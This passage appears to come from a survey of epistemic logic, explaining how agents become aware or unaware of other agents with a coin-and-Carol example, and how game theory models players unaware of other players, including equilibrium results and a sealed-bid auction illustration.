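The simplest way to model the effect is to add Carol to Ann's awareness set and leave the arrows unchanged. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define events that do the same with facts. Each event specifies what every agent becomes aware of and stops being aware of, and can also convey information in the usual way. In their example, Alfred, a football fan, is looking for a score when he sees a headline about a rugby match. He becomes aware of the match without learning who won.

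This gives the wrong result for Ann. Carol knows which side is up at both H and T, so Ann already knows implicitly that Carol knows. Once Carol enters Ann's awareness set, this knowledge becomes explicit, and Ann knows that Carol has seen the coin even though Bob has not told her.

A better model has two more worlds, H′ and T′, where Carol is next door but has not looked. Ann cannot tell any of the four worlds apart. Bob knows whether Carol has looked, so he confuses H only with T, and H′ only with T′. Carol confuses only H′ with T′. The difference between this model and the original matters only after Bob speaks. Until then, Ann has not heard of Carol, so the two models match in every respect she is aware of, and her explicit knowledge is the same in both.

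What Ann knows then depends on how she heard of Carol. If Bob had asked, "Is Carol around?", the model would also need worlds without Carol. If he had said, "Carol is next door, and she has seen the coin", the worlds H and T would be enough.

| Does Ann explicitly know this? | Before | "Is Carol about?" | "Carol is next door" | "… and she has seen the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob does not know which side is up | yes | yes | yes | yes |
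| Carol is present or she is not | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann does not know whether Carol is present | no | yes | no | no |
| Carol is present | no | no | yes | yes |
| Carol is present and knows which side is up | no | no | no | yes |

Ann was unaware of Carol before Bob asked his question, and now she is unsure about her. She has gained knowledge from the question, although Bob told her nothing, because she now knows that there is something about Carol she does not know.

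Van Ditmarsch and French therefore define a change of awareness by quantifying over all the ways it can happen. Roughly, "after Ann becomes aware of Carol, φ" is true if φ is true in every model where Ann is aware of Carol and that differs from the present one only with respect to Carol. A companion operator requires φ to be true in at least one such model. Ann knows in all of these models that Carol is either present or absent, but she knows in only some of them that Carol has seen the coin. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) also starts from a rule about how a model can change when an agent becomes aware of a new formula, and applies it to agents who have beliefs about how others will react to becoming more aware.

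Bob could have told Ann, "Carol is next door, and you have never heard of her." Like Moore's sentence, this is true when he says it but becomes false once she understands it. At that moment, Bob also stops knowing that Ann is unaware of Carol.

### Forgetting others and discovering oneself

If Ann later forgets Carol, Carol drops out of Ann's awareness set, and Ann loses all explicit knowledge that mentions Carol but keeps the rest. For example, if Carol had told Ann that the coin lay heads up, Ann would still know this but could no longer know who had told her.

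If forgetting only shrinks the awareness set, it destroys no information, so Ann regains all her old knowledge about Carol as soon as someone mentions Carol again. This is realistic if the name slipped Ann's mind for a moment, but not if Carol is an acquaintance from thirty years ago. Quantifying over the ways of becoming aware allows for both cases, because the new model may have more worlds than the one Ann started with.

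An agent can also be missing from her *own* awareness set. Suppose Ann can see that the coin lies heads up but has no concept of herself. She explicitly knows h, but the formula X_a h mentions Ann, so she is not aware of it. X_a X_a h is therefore false, and positive introspection fails. For the same reason, she cannot know that there is something she does not know. If she becomes aware of herself, positive and negative introspection hold again for everything else she is aware of. Naumov and Pavlova, who treat awareness as a form of knowledge, exclude such agents with an axiom.

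### Games with an unknown player

In standard game theory, it is common knowledge who is playing. Most work on games with unawareness relaxes the assumption that everyone knows which *moves* are available, but some of the results also cover unknown players.

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, study games in which players move in turn. They describe such a game by a set of game trees, one for the modeller and one for each version of the game that some player might take to be the real one. A strategy profile gives each player a separate strategy for each version that player may believe in. The profile is a *generalized Nash equilibrium* if each strategy is a best response in its version, given the other strategies. They prove that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium by turning it into a standard game, in which everyone is aware of all the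 moves, and showing that the equilibria of the two games correspond one to one.

Halpern and Rêgo's examples all concern moves. In one, player A would let player B move next if A knew which move B was going to make, but A is unaware of that move and ends the game instead. The definition also allows a player's version of the game to leave out other players, so the theorem applies to such versions too, but only in a limited range of cases. Every complete course of play in the player's version must correspond to one in the real game, and nobody may take over a missing player's moves. Ann's version can therefore omit Carol only if the real game can end without Carol making a move. Halpern and Rêgo drop the first requirement for players who know that they are unaware of some moves.

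*Bayesian games with unawareness and unawareness perfection* (Meier and Schipper, 2014) covers games in which players choose at the same time and may be uncertain about one another's beliefs. According to Schipper's survey, the paper explicitly models unawareness of players as well as of actions, and proves that an equilibrium exists. Yossi Feinberg proved the same for his own models, which describe how each player views the game, how she thinks the others view it, and so on.

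An equilibrium of this kind can be very bad for the unaware player. Suppose Bob is selling a painting to the highest bidder, and bids must be in whole dollars. The painting is worth $10 to Ann and to Carol. Ann believes that she is the only bidder and offers $1. Carol knows that Ann has never heard of her and offers $2. Each has made the best possible bid in the game as she understands it, and Carol gets the painting.

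Meier and Schipper's best-known further result concerns awareness of actions, not of players. They show that a Nash equilibrium is robust to doubts about whether one's opponents are aware of all their actions if and only if no player in it uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

Schipper doubts that equilibrium is the right notion once players can discover new things during a game. One common way to justify equilibrium is to assume that people have played the game often enough to learn what the others do. But Ann cannot have learned how Carol bids if she has never heard of Carol, and if Carol reveals herself halfway through an auction, Ann's experience does not determine which equilibrium they should now expect. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper instead use *rationalizability*, which rules out only those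 beliefs about the other players' strategies that are inconsistent with those players being rational. Under this approach, when Carol makes herself known, Ann should ask what Carol hopes to gain by it.
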